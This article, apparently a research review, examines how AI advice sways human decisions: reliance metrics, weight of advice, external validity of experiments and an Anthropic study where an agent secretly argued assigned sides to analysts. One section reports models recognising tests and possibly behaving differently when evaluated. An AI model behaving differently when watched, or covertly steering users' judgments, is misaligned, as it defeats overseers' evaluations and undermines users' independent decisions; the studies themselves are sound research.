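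A reply can meet every grading criterion and still sway a decision. A chatbot could tell a patient considering an operation that 90 in 100 patients survive it, or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements are true and both replies would pass, but she might well agree to the operation after the first and refuse it after the second. The same can happen when a chatbot describes one option in three warm paragraphs and the other in a line, or mentions one option first. The manipulation tests covered later measure people's choices instead of grading the replies.

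Ibrahim and colleagues add that replies can look harmless individually but have a worrying effect together. A chatbot probably does little damage by telling a user once that her brother sounds selfish. But if it finds fault with her family in every conversation, it may influence whether she goes home for the holidays, even though each reply would pass a test that grades replies one at a time.

### Models that recognise a test

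A model's test score is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when tested, and models can often tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

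This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show that a model checks for one unprompted during a conversation, or acts differently as a result. There is some evidence that models distinguish tests from ordinary prompts internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could separate the two using the internal activity of each of six models, with scores above 0.7 on the same measure. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising a test.

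How much this weakens a test depends on which part of the test looks artificial. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes two cases in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). In the first, the task itself looks artificial, for example because the stakes are implausibly high. If real users will bring the same task, the model will probably respond to it the same way, so the test is still a fair sample of its behaviour. In the second, the test environment looks artificial, for example because it contains an obviously fake database. Real use won't include that clue, so the test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave. A medical chatbot that gives cautious, balanced advice only when the patient looks invented would pass its tests and then advise real patients less carefully.

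### Would better models and interfaces close the gap?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were two years old by 2026, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what models can do. They expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit.

Some encouraging evidence suggests that newer models are better at asking for missing symptoms, which would directly address the first of the two losses. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical facts one at a time before giving a diagnosis and treatment. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 per cent overall, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.2 per cent. Newer models tended to score higher. The correlation between release date and score was 0.51, so release date accounts for about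 a quarter of the variation. But the models got a clear answer to each request, which a worried patient may not give.

Model-only tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underrated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the system had been forced to pick one of four letters and prevented from asking questions. They ran 17 scenarios on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that exam style and as messages like those a patient might write, and concluded that the format caused the failures. This is a good reason to distrust exam-style scores, whether high or low, but it doesn't show what patients would do with the replies, since no patients took part.

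In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google (2025) built a chatbot that asks for context before giving a definite answer. Its interface shows its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. In a blinded comparison, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this chatbot and with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. They rated the new chatbot as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. Using real concerns improves on invented scenarios, but the researchers measured participants' opinions of the conversations. They didn't check whether anyone reached a correct conclusion, and they had told participants not to act on the advice.

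Better questions from the chatbot may not be enough, judging by the figures from Bean and colleagues. Suppose a new model drew out every relevant symptom, so that a correct condition came up in 95 per cent of conversations instead of 69. If people still included only half of those conditions in their answers, about 47 per cent of answers would name a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group, which used search engines and health websites. To beat that, the chatbot would also have to help people tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones, perhaps by making fewer suggestions.

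## Which measures of influence do experiments use, and what do they miss?

Someone who can tell a program's right suggestions from its wrong ones will follow it less often than someone who accepts everything, but will make better decisions. So recording how often people follow advice isn't enough.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers that tried to measure whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported accuracy, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answers. Twenty used a two-step design, in which participants decide alone, see the advice and may then revise their answer.

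### Two doctors and 100 scans

An invented example shows how these measures relate. For each of 100 scans, Doctor A says whether it shows a fracture, sees a program's answer, and then gives her final answer. Her first answer is right for 70 scans, and the program's is right for 80.

| Doctor A's first answer | Program's answer | Scans | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
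| Right | Right | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 | 23 |

Her accuracy rises from 70 to 77 per cent. Like the loan officer's 15 extra approvals, this gain is a net figure, because the program led her to correct 14 wrong answers and to change 7 right answers to wrong ones. An average over many doctors can hide losses in the same way. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool.

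The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the program's. Doctor A's rate of 87 per cent overstates the program's influence on her, because on 66 scans she had given the same answer as the program before she saw its advice.

The switch rate is the share of answers that people change after seeing the advice. Doctor A changed 21 of her 100 answers, or 62 per cent of the 34 on which the program disagreed with her. Some researchers divide by all cases and others by disagreements only, so published switch rates may not be comparable. Careful experimenters add a group that answers twice without advice, to allow for the effect of a second look.

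### Why agreement cannot show over-reliance

Suppose Doctor B gives the same first answers as Doctor A and also switches 21 times. She switches to the program's answer on 21 of the 22 scans where it was right and she was wrong, and keeps her own answer on all 12 where she was right and it was wrong.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 87% | 87% |
| Switch rate | 21% | 21% |
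| Final accuracy | 77% | 91% |
| Wrong answers corrected when the program was right | 14 of 22 (64%) | 21 of 22 (95%) |
| Right answers kept when the program was wrong | 5 of 12 (42%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |

Doctor A and Doctor B have identical agreement and switch rates, even though Doctor A over-relied on the program seven times and Doctor B never did. Their rates in the last two rows differ. Raees and Papangelis trace these two rates to Schemmer and colleagues, who call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference, so a person who relies perfectly would score 100 per cent on both.

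Ten of the 22 papers used a simpler method, which counts every final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Doctor A gave 15 such answers. But on eight of those scans, she had made the same mistake before the program gave its advice, so the advice didn't help her but didn't mislead her either.

To calculate the more precise rates, experimenters must ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice, and giving that answer can change how a person treats the advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the recommendation. Among the few techniques that have improved reliance, Raees and Papangelis include those that force people to think first. Experiments that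 ask for an answer first may therefore understate over-reliance in a workplace where the program's answer is on the screen from the start.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 40 days, a program estimates 60, and he settles on 55. The weight is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 15/20 = 0.75, so he moved three quarters of the way from his estimate to the program's. A weight of 0 means he ignored the program, and 1 means he adopted its estimate.

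The formula leaves out the true answer, so the builder's weight is 0.75 whether the advice helped or hurt his accuracy. If the job takes 58 days, the advice cut his error from 18 days to 3, but if it takes 42, the advice raised his error from 2 days to 13. An average weight is also ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice or that half the participants ignored it and the other half adopted it completely.

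The measure works badly when the advice is close to what the person already thought. If the builder starts at 58, hears 60 and ends at 63, the weight is 2.5, although he moved only five days. If he starts at exactly 60, the formula divides by zero. Researchers commonly cap extreme values at 0 and 1 and drop the undefined ones. But advice that matches a person's first guess can still influence him, for example by making him confident enough to sign a contract without asking a colleague.

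### Trust ratings and stand-in tasks

Asking people whether they trust a system is easier than working out which decisions it changed. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness alongside measures of behaviour. These ratings can fail to reflect the system's influence on decisions. A person may trust a program highly because it usually agrees with her, or follow one she distrusts because she has no good alternative.

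Buçinca and colleagues tested whether such ratings identify the better design. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate. Six of the judgements were wrong. The AI explained its judgements either by showing four similar plates of known fat content or by listing the ingredients it had recognised and their fat content.

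In one version, 183 people saw the meals' true fat content and had to predict the AI's decision. Researchers often use this kind of stand-in, usually called a proxy task, to check whether an explanation makes a system understandable. In the other version, people saw the AI's recommendation and had to judge the meals themselves, which is closer to how people would use such a system.

People who did the proxy task, predicting the AI's answers, preferred and trusted the example plates more. People who did the realistic task, making their own decisions, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the example plates. A designer who chose by the ratings from the realistic task would therefore have picked the explanation that was worse for catching mistakes. A designer who chose by the ratings from the proxy task would have picked the example plates,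 but would have been wrong about which explanation people prefer when making decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues' explanation is that a proxy task forces people to study the AI, whereas someone making a decision can glance at it and move on. They also asked people to think aloud while deciding. The transcripts helped explain people's preferences, but talking through each choice also seemed to make participants put in more effort than they otherwise would.

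The experiment doesn't settle which style of explanation is better in general. Raees and Papangelis list evidence that rule-based explanations like the ingredient lists improved reliance, but also several studies in which examples made no difference. The warning about ratings has broader support. Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when its explanations were misleading as when they were truthful.

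### When is it a mistake to follow wrong advice?

Researchers often conclude that people who followed wrong advice were biased or irrational. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that most experiments cannot support this conclusion. They examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which claimed to have found flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision.

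By their standard, participants need to know the possible answers, how the information on the screen relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score each choice. The right decision is the one with the best expected score given that information, even if it turns out badly.

Hullman and colleagues use the example of a person who sees a weather forecast and decides whether to take an umbrella. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of rain is 30 per cent, and that she loses 1 point for carrying the umbrella and 5 for getting wet. Leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, so she should take it. It will stay dry on seven out of ten such days, and a researcher who compared her choice with the weather would mark her wrong on all seven. If she lost only 2 points for getting wet, the expected loss would be 0.6 and she should leave the umbrella at home. Participants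 who don't know how many points each outcome loses have to guess, and two people who guess differently are solving different problems.

The same reasoning complicates the measures of reliance. Suppose Doctor A knows that the program is right about 80 per cent of scans and that she is right about 70 per cent, but she cannot tell which of its answers to doubt. Her best policy is to follow it every time. She would then be right about 80 scans instead of 77, but she would abandon all 12 of her correct answers on scans the program got wrong, and so get the worst possible score for self-reliance. A high rate of over-reliance can come from a sensible policy, so a hospital that wanted to reduce it would have to help her recognise the doubtful answers.

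Hullman and colleagues' objection applies to claims about how well people reason. An experiment that fails their standard can still use random assignment to show that advice changed people's decisions.

### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

Most experiments on advice require an answer, so they miss people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know. A July 2026 study by Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi always let participants say they didn't know. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, 3,132 people answered difficult questions across five experiments. The AI's suggestions were wrong by design.

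When people saw an AI suggestion, they became much less likely to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. In some conditions, the researchers paid people for right answers and penalised them for wrong ones, which made it safer to admit not knowing, but this reduced the effect only slightly.

The usual definition of over-reliance would leave out much of this harm. Suppose that, without advice, 30 out of 100 people would answer correctly, 20 would answer wrongly and 50 would say they did not know. With wrong advice, 10 answer correctly, 80 answer wrongly and 10 say they do not know. A researcher measuring over-reliance would count the 20 lost correct answers but not the 40 people who gave up a safe "I don't know", because they would not have answered correctly without the advice either. At work those 40 might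 matter more, because a nurse who knows she is unsure can ask someone.

The drop in accuracy doesn't measure how often a real chatbot misleads people, because the researchers made every suggestion wrong. By Hullman and colleagues' test, answering was reasonable for participants who assumed that the AI would be right nine times out of ten, and only those with reason to expect bad advice were clearly making a mistake. The rise in confidence is harder to justify if it persisted after people had seen the AI fail.

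### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Many professional decisions have no single right answer, so accuracy cannot measure influence on them. On 27 October 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment on such decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises it. Fifty professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code for the user. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model.

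The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice programme. They had to estimate how much the programme raised the farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand the programme. They faced four choices, each between two defensible options. One, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, was whether to measure productivity as harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. The others were which method of comparison to use, whether the estimate should cover all the cooperative's farms or only those in the programme, and how to weight the data.

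For each choice, the researchers picked a side for the agent at random, with equal odds, and gave it hidden instructions to argue for that side. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they also instructed it to stay honest, never falsify data and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

The analysts chose the agent's side 86 per cent of the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the rate for each choice: 92 per cent for the measure of productivity, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the method of comparison and 81 for the scope of the estimate.

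Agreement is a good measure here, although it was a poor one for the two doctors, because the coin toss shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Call the two options A and B. If the agent argues for each equally often, then

agreement = ½ × [share choosing A when the agent argues for A + share choosing B when it argues for B]

The share choosing B is 1 minus the share choosing A, so the equation rearranges to

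(share choosing A when the agent argues for A) − (share choosing A when it argues for B) = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

If the agent was equally persuasive on both sides, 86 per cent of analysts chose A when it argued for A and 14 per cent chose A when it argued for B. If it was more persuasive on one side, the shares could be, say, 96 and 24 per cent, but the difference would still be 72 points. As long as nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, this means that in 72 per cent of decisions the analyst would have chosen whichever option the agent argued for. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless, and the coin matched that choice half the time, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

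The 72 points are the difference between the results of an agent that pushes one way and an agent that pushes the other, whereas influence, as defined earlier, is the difference between having the system and not having it. Suppose 86 per cent of analysts chose A when the agent argued for A, and 14 per cent did when it argued for B. If half of them would have chosen A working alone, the agent moved them by 36 points in each direction. If 70 per cent would have, arguing for A moved them by only 16 points and arguing for B by 56.

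The researchers could not estimate this baseline well, because only 11 analysts worked without an agent, and they had chosen to do so. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that these 11 took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 analysts with the agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The 11 also had less experience on average, so the difference may not be due to the agent.

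### When the analysts already had a view

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. They changed their choice 60 per cent of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed with them, a difference of 54 percentage points. The 6 per cent is a rough measure of how often people change their minds without being persuaded to.

These rates rest on few decisions. KIberblick reports that the agent gave its opinion first in 77 per cent of the 200 decisions, which leaves about 46 in which an analyst had already taken a position. If the agent opposed about half of those positions, agreement was roughly 77 per cent among them. Since the overall rate was 86 per cent, agreement must then have been about 89 per cent where the agent gave its opinion first. By the formula above, the side the agent took made a difference of about 77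 points where it went first, and 54 points where the analyst did. Committing to a position first may make people harder to sway, but the analysts who did so may also have been more knowledgeable.

The agent argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, but it did not deceive anyone. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency for later judgments to move towards the first number or proposal in a discussion.

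### The final recommendation

The researchers also had the agent favour one side on the final recommendation, where its influence was weaker. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. This 18-percentage-point difference is a quarter of the 72-point difference for the earlier choices.

With 50 people, chance could produce a gap of that size. TecnoAndroid reports p-values of 0.037 for a simple comparison and 0.069 for the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics. A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the agent's side made no difference. Only the 0.037 is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Both values come from one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would roughly double them.

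By this stage the analysts had a numerical estimate to compare with the cooperative's threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent gain in productivity, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In a supplementary analysis, the researchers could correctly predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from those choices alone, whereas making the same guess for every analyst would have been right at most about 55 per cent of the time. So the agent probably affected the recommendation mainly through the method, and an experimenter who recorded only its direct influence on the final decision would have missed most of that effect.

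Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin warn against expecting the same influence in ordinary work. They strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect of those preferences, and they used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

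However, agents favour some options even without hidden instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without such instructions, it picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Analysts at different firms who use the same model might therefore all be steered towards the same options. Comparing the analysts could not reveal this influence, and their agreement might look like independent confirmation.

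### What people say influenced them

Asking the analysts would have revealed little of this influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Mediafax reports that only 15 per cent credited the agent, while KIberblick reports that only 15 per cent mentioned it at all. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its views, and those who always followed it were as confident in their recommendations as the others.

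An analyst may leave the agent out of a written justification for innocent reasons. People seldom credit the colleague who suggested an argument, and a report to a client is supposed to give reasons, not their origin. The final questionnaire provides stronger evidence. In it, 52 per cent said the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced those who said it had guided them.

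People also misjudge other effects of AI. A trial by the research organisation METR found that software developers misjudged how much time it saved them. The problem is not specific to AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed prices influenced their valuations as strongly as they influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the professionals denied it and cited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment.

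## Why might people decide differently in an experiment than at work?

The manipulated prices swayed the estate agents as strongly as the students, so an experiment with students alone would have given roughly the right answer for the professionals. Researchers can't count on that, because their volunteers often know less than the people who will use the system, have less to lose, and work under different conditions.

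A laboratory condition biases the measured influence of an AI system only if it changes decisions made with the system more or less than it changes decisions made without it. Suppose taking part in a study makes a radiologist more careful, and she reads five more scans in every hundred correctly, with or without the AI system. Both of her scores are higher than they would be at work, but the gap between them is the same.

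Egami and Hartman (2023) sort the differences that can matter into four dimensions of external validity, which *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) lists as populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For example, a hospital might have only an experiment to help it predict how a chatbot will influence its doctors. The population may differ because the volunteers were students, and the treatment may differ because the researchers wrote the prompts. The outcome may be a diagnosis on a form, while the hospital cares about the medical treatment a patient gets. The context may be a quiet room with no patients. To apply the result, the hospital has to assume that none of these differences changes the average effect.

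### Lay volunteers and simulated systems

Experiments usually recruit different people from those who make the decisions at work. Of the 22 studies of reliance on AI that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In 45 per cent of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Half of the studies acknowledged the problem.

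Testing lay people probably makes AI advice look more influential than it would be among professionals. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites research in which novices relied heavily on advice, while experts tended to dismiss it even when ignoring it could make their decisions worse. A lay sample would then overstate both how much a system helps expert decisions and how much it harms them. The evidence for this is fairly good, but the estate agents are an exception, and the analysts in Anthropic's experiment may be another. Those analysts were new to farming, though, so familiarity with the kind of case may matter more than job title.

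The system people use in an experiment often differs too. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated system, which only imitates an AI. The direction of the resulting bias depends on how the researchers chose the system's mistakes. If they scattered errors at random, some would fall on easy cases where anyone would notice them, and the experiment would understate over-reliance. Over-reliance would be overstated if they picked errors that they expected people to believe.

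### Ten dental specialists and the missing patient

*Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment whose participants pointed out its flaws. The researchers had built DoctOral-AI, a prototype that classifies a photographed mouth sore as cancer, an ulcer or an injury. They wanted to compare two versions of its screen, one that showed all the information at once and one that revealed it in stages. Ten dental specialists diagnosed a series of photographs, each time committing to an answer before seeing the program's. Three of the specialists had less than two years' experience and three had more than fifteen.

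The program had little influence. The average weight of advice was 0.10 with the first screen and 0.14 with the second, although the researchers had hoped that revealing information in stages would reduce over-reliance. With ten people, the difference may be due to chance. Less experienced specialists were less accurate and gained more from the advice, which fits the pattern for novices.

In an interview, one senior clinician told the researchers, "We don't actually work this way," and explained that with a real patient the diagnosis would also depend on braces, smoking and age. The photographs in the experiment came with none of this information. Someone who has only the same information as the program has few grounds for disagreeing with it, so leaving out context should make the program more influential in the experiment than at work.

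The missing context might not have made the decisions better. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites a long line of studies in which statistical predictions matched or beat those of human experts, despite the common belief that experts learn something valuable by meeting the person. If a dentist overrules the program because her patient has never smoked, she has resisted its influence, but she may be wrong.

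The specialists also said that they would consult such a program mainly for difficult or ambiguous cases, whereas the experiment gave them one photograph after another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 sores are difficult, and that the program's advice changes the diagnosis in 30 per cent of difficult cases and 5 per cent of easy ones. If an experiment showed dentists the advice every time, they would change 10 diagnoses per hundred (6 difficult and 4 easy). If they consulted the program only for difficult cases, they would change 6 per hundred, which is 30 per cent of the cases in which they used it. The experiment would therefore overstate the program's influence across all cases and understate its influence in the cases where dentists consult it.

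### Low stakes and spare attention

A volunteer who misdiagnoses an invented patient loses at most a small payment. Checking advice takes effort, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a right answer is worth much more to them than the effort it takes. Low stakes should therefore make people over-rely on AI more in experiments than at work. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), described earlier, also found that people asked for AI advice less often when they were paid for correct answers, though it calls this evidence preliminary.

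Extrapolating from stakes of a few pounds to a patient's life is a large step. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to raise the stakes beyond money by telling some participants that the disease in the task was life-threatening and others that it was mild, but all of them could work out that nobody would die. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), which had online participants judge simulated workflows, cautions that people might respond differently if they faced personal risk or had a continuing relationship with the professional. The direction of this bias is likely but not certain, and its size at real stakes is unknown.

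Volunteers also have only one thing to do, whereas a doctor short of time may not open the advice. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) lists time pressure among the causes of diagnostic error. Even people with time to spare often don't look, though. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), 20 untrained volunteers searching mammograms (breast X-rays) could call up a program's markings whenever they wanted, but did so in only 34 per cent of trials. An experiment that puts the markings on every image will overstate their influence wherever looking is optional, and this bias has the clearest direction of any in this section.

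People who are rushed at work may also question the advice less once they have seen it, in which case laboratory tests understate over-reliance. But Turchi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others which suggests that making many similar decisions without a break, as participants usually do in experiments, makes people complacent. Clinicians who see two puzzling cases a day might therefore over-rely on the advice less than participants who judge fifty in an hour.

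### Colleagues, liability and being watched

Volunteers in an experiment normally decide alone and don't risk being sued for their decisions. Turchi and colleagues quote a finding that other people influence trust in an AI system more than its own features do. That influence could raise or lower trust, since a respected consultant may tell junior doctors to take the program's warnings seriously or to ignore them. Fear of a lawsuit could also have either effect. A doctor might obey a warning she doubts because ignoring it would look terrible afterwards, or she might double-check every recommendation because she will answer for the result. Without evidence from the workplace in question, there is no good basis for guessing whether people there would rely on the system more or less than volunteers do.

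Participants know that researchers are studying them and may change their behaviour as a result, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. This matters only if it changes decisions made with the AI's help more than decisions made without it. That could happen, since some volunteers will follow the advice because they assume the researchers want them to, while others will reject it to show that they can think for themselves.

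People who know they are being studied may decide differently even in their own workplace, and the effect of knowing is difficult to isolate. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013; described in the next section) found that radiologists missed 12 per cent of cancers in a laboratory session and 30 per cent of the same cancers when researchers added them, unannounced, to normal work. The radiologists knew they were reading test cases only in the laboratory, but cancer was also about fifty times as common there, so the difference can't be attributed to that knowledge alone.

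### When the condition is rare

According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 North American women, whereas the standard laboratory search task includes a target in half its trials. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and want more evidence before they report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* calls the effect of rarity "very robust" and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

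Rarity almost certainly changes unassisted decisions, but its effect on a program's influence is less simple. People who miss more cancers on their own leave more for the program to catch, so its correct markings could help more in a clinic than in a laboratory. Its mistakes can also do more damage. Kunar cites experiments in which a marking in the wrong place made people miss more targets when targets were rare. For both reasons, a test set with many cancers understates the program's influence.

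False alarms have the opposite effect. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of scans with cancer and 10 per cent of scans without it. In a laboratory set of 1,000 scans, half of them with cancer, it raises 500 flags, and 450 are correct. In a clinic where four in 1,000 women have cancer, it raises about 103 flags per 1,000 women, and three or four are correct. A radiologist who learns that only about one flag in 30 is correct will probably pay less attention to them than a volunteer for whom nine in ten are correct. Which effect is larger will depend on the program and the clinic.

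### How advice on one case changes the next

The radiologist who stops trusting the flags is responding to earlier cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show that such responses undermine the stable unit treatment value assumption, which most trials of decision support rely on. In a bail trial, this assumption means that a judge's decision on one defendant can depend on whether that defendant's file includes a risk score, but not on which other files include one. The loan officer violated the assumption by applying the system's rules of thumb to files reviewed without its help, and Raji and Liu describe other violations.

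Raji and Liu define a judge's responsiveness as the chance that she follows the score's recommendation when she would otherwise have decided differently. In their three alternative models, responsiveness depends on what she has seen so far, whereas earlier researchers had usually treated it as a fixed trait.

| Model | The judge's responsiveness | Consequence for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | Rises with the share of her cases that carry a score | Showing scores in half of her cases understates the effect of showing them in all |
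| Capacity constraint | Falls as she sees more "high risk" scores, because she can act on only so many | Showing scores in half of her cases overstates the effect of showing them in all |
| Low trust | Falls as she sees more scores turn out wrong | A less accurate score has a smaller measured effect |

The reasoning behind the first model is that people like to be consistent. A judge who sees a score in only some of her cases may decide to ignore it, so that she can treat all defendants alike. In the simplest version,

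responsiveness = b + a × (share of earlier cases with a score)

where b is her responsiveness before she has seen any scores and a is how much exposure adds. Let ρ (rho) be the difference between the share of defendants the score would have her detain and the share she would detain alone. The score's measured effect on detentions is then ρ times her responsiveness.

Raji and Liu compare two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. In the first, each judge sees scores in half of her cases. In the second, one judge sees scores in all her cases and the other in none. With b = 0.2, a = 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, responsiveness in the first trial settles at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the measured effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, or 15 extra detentions per hundred cases. In the second, the judge with scores has a responsiveness of 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, and the measured effect is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 per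 hundred. The gap is always a × ρ / 2, here 9 per hundred. A court that planned to show the score in every case would need the second figure, but most trials are of the first kind.

Under the capacity model, the first trial instead overstates the effect of full use by a × ρ × γ / 2, where γ (gamma) is the share of scores that are "high risk". The same trial can therefore overstate or understate the effect, depending on whether repeated exposure wears the judge out or makes her more responsive.

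To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu took the records of the Dane County bail trial and reassigned the cases from its single judge to two or three imaginary ones who followed the models. Changing how they divided the scores among these judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The measured effect shrank when they lowered the threshold at which a score counted as high risk, and grew when they corrected some of the recommendations, only about 54 per cent of which had been accurate.

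Raji and Liu built this behaviour into their simulations, so the results show how far off an estimate could be if real judges behaved this way, not whether they do. Imai and colleagues, who ran the original trial, had found no statistically significant signs that one case affected another. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share with scores at one half, so it could not have detected a response to that share. They acknowledge that the low-trust model fits bail poorly, because a judge often doesn't learn whether a score was right before the next case.

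In laboratory experiments, the researchers decide how many cases come with advice and how much of it is wrong. In the experiment with photographs of meals, a quarter of the AI's judgements were wrong. If only one in fifty had been wrong, people might have treated every judgement differently, including the correct ones.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Researchers can correct for some of these differences after the experiment. If a system influences novices and experts differently, and the laboratory had the wrong mix of the two, they can measure the effect in each group and combine the results in the proportions found at work:

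field effect = sum over groups of (effect in the group × the group's share in the field)

Suppose a program raises novices' accuracy by 20 points and experts' by 5. A laboratory sample with 80 per cent novices gives

0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points

In a workplace where only 20 per cent are novices, the formula gives

0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points

Nobody's response to the program has changed, but the average has fallen by more than half. The calculation for the Marburg students worked the same way, but with kinds of case instead of kinds of people.

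The corrected figure is less precise than the original. If the laboratory tested 80 novices and 20 experts, the new estimate depends mostly on the 20 experts, and its margin of error is about 1.8 times as wide as before (assuming that results vary equally within each group). The correction can't be calculated if the study had no experts, which would be a common problem because so few of the reliance studies recruited them. The groups must also reflect the differences that affect the results. If the experts who volunteered were unusually keen on AI, their 5 points may be too high for their colleagues, and reweighting by experience won't reveal the error.

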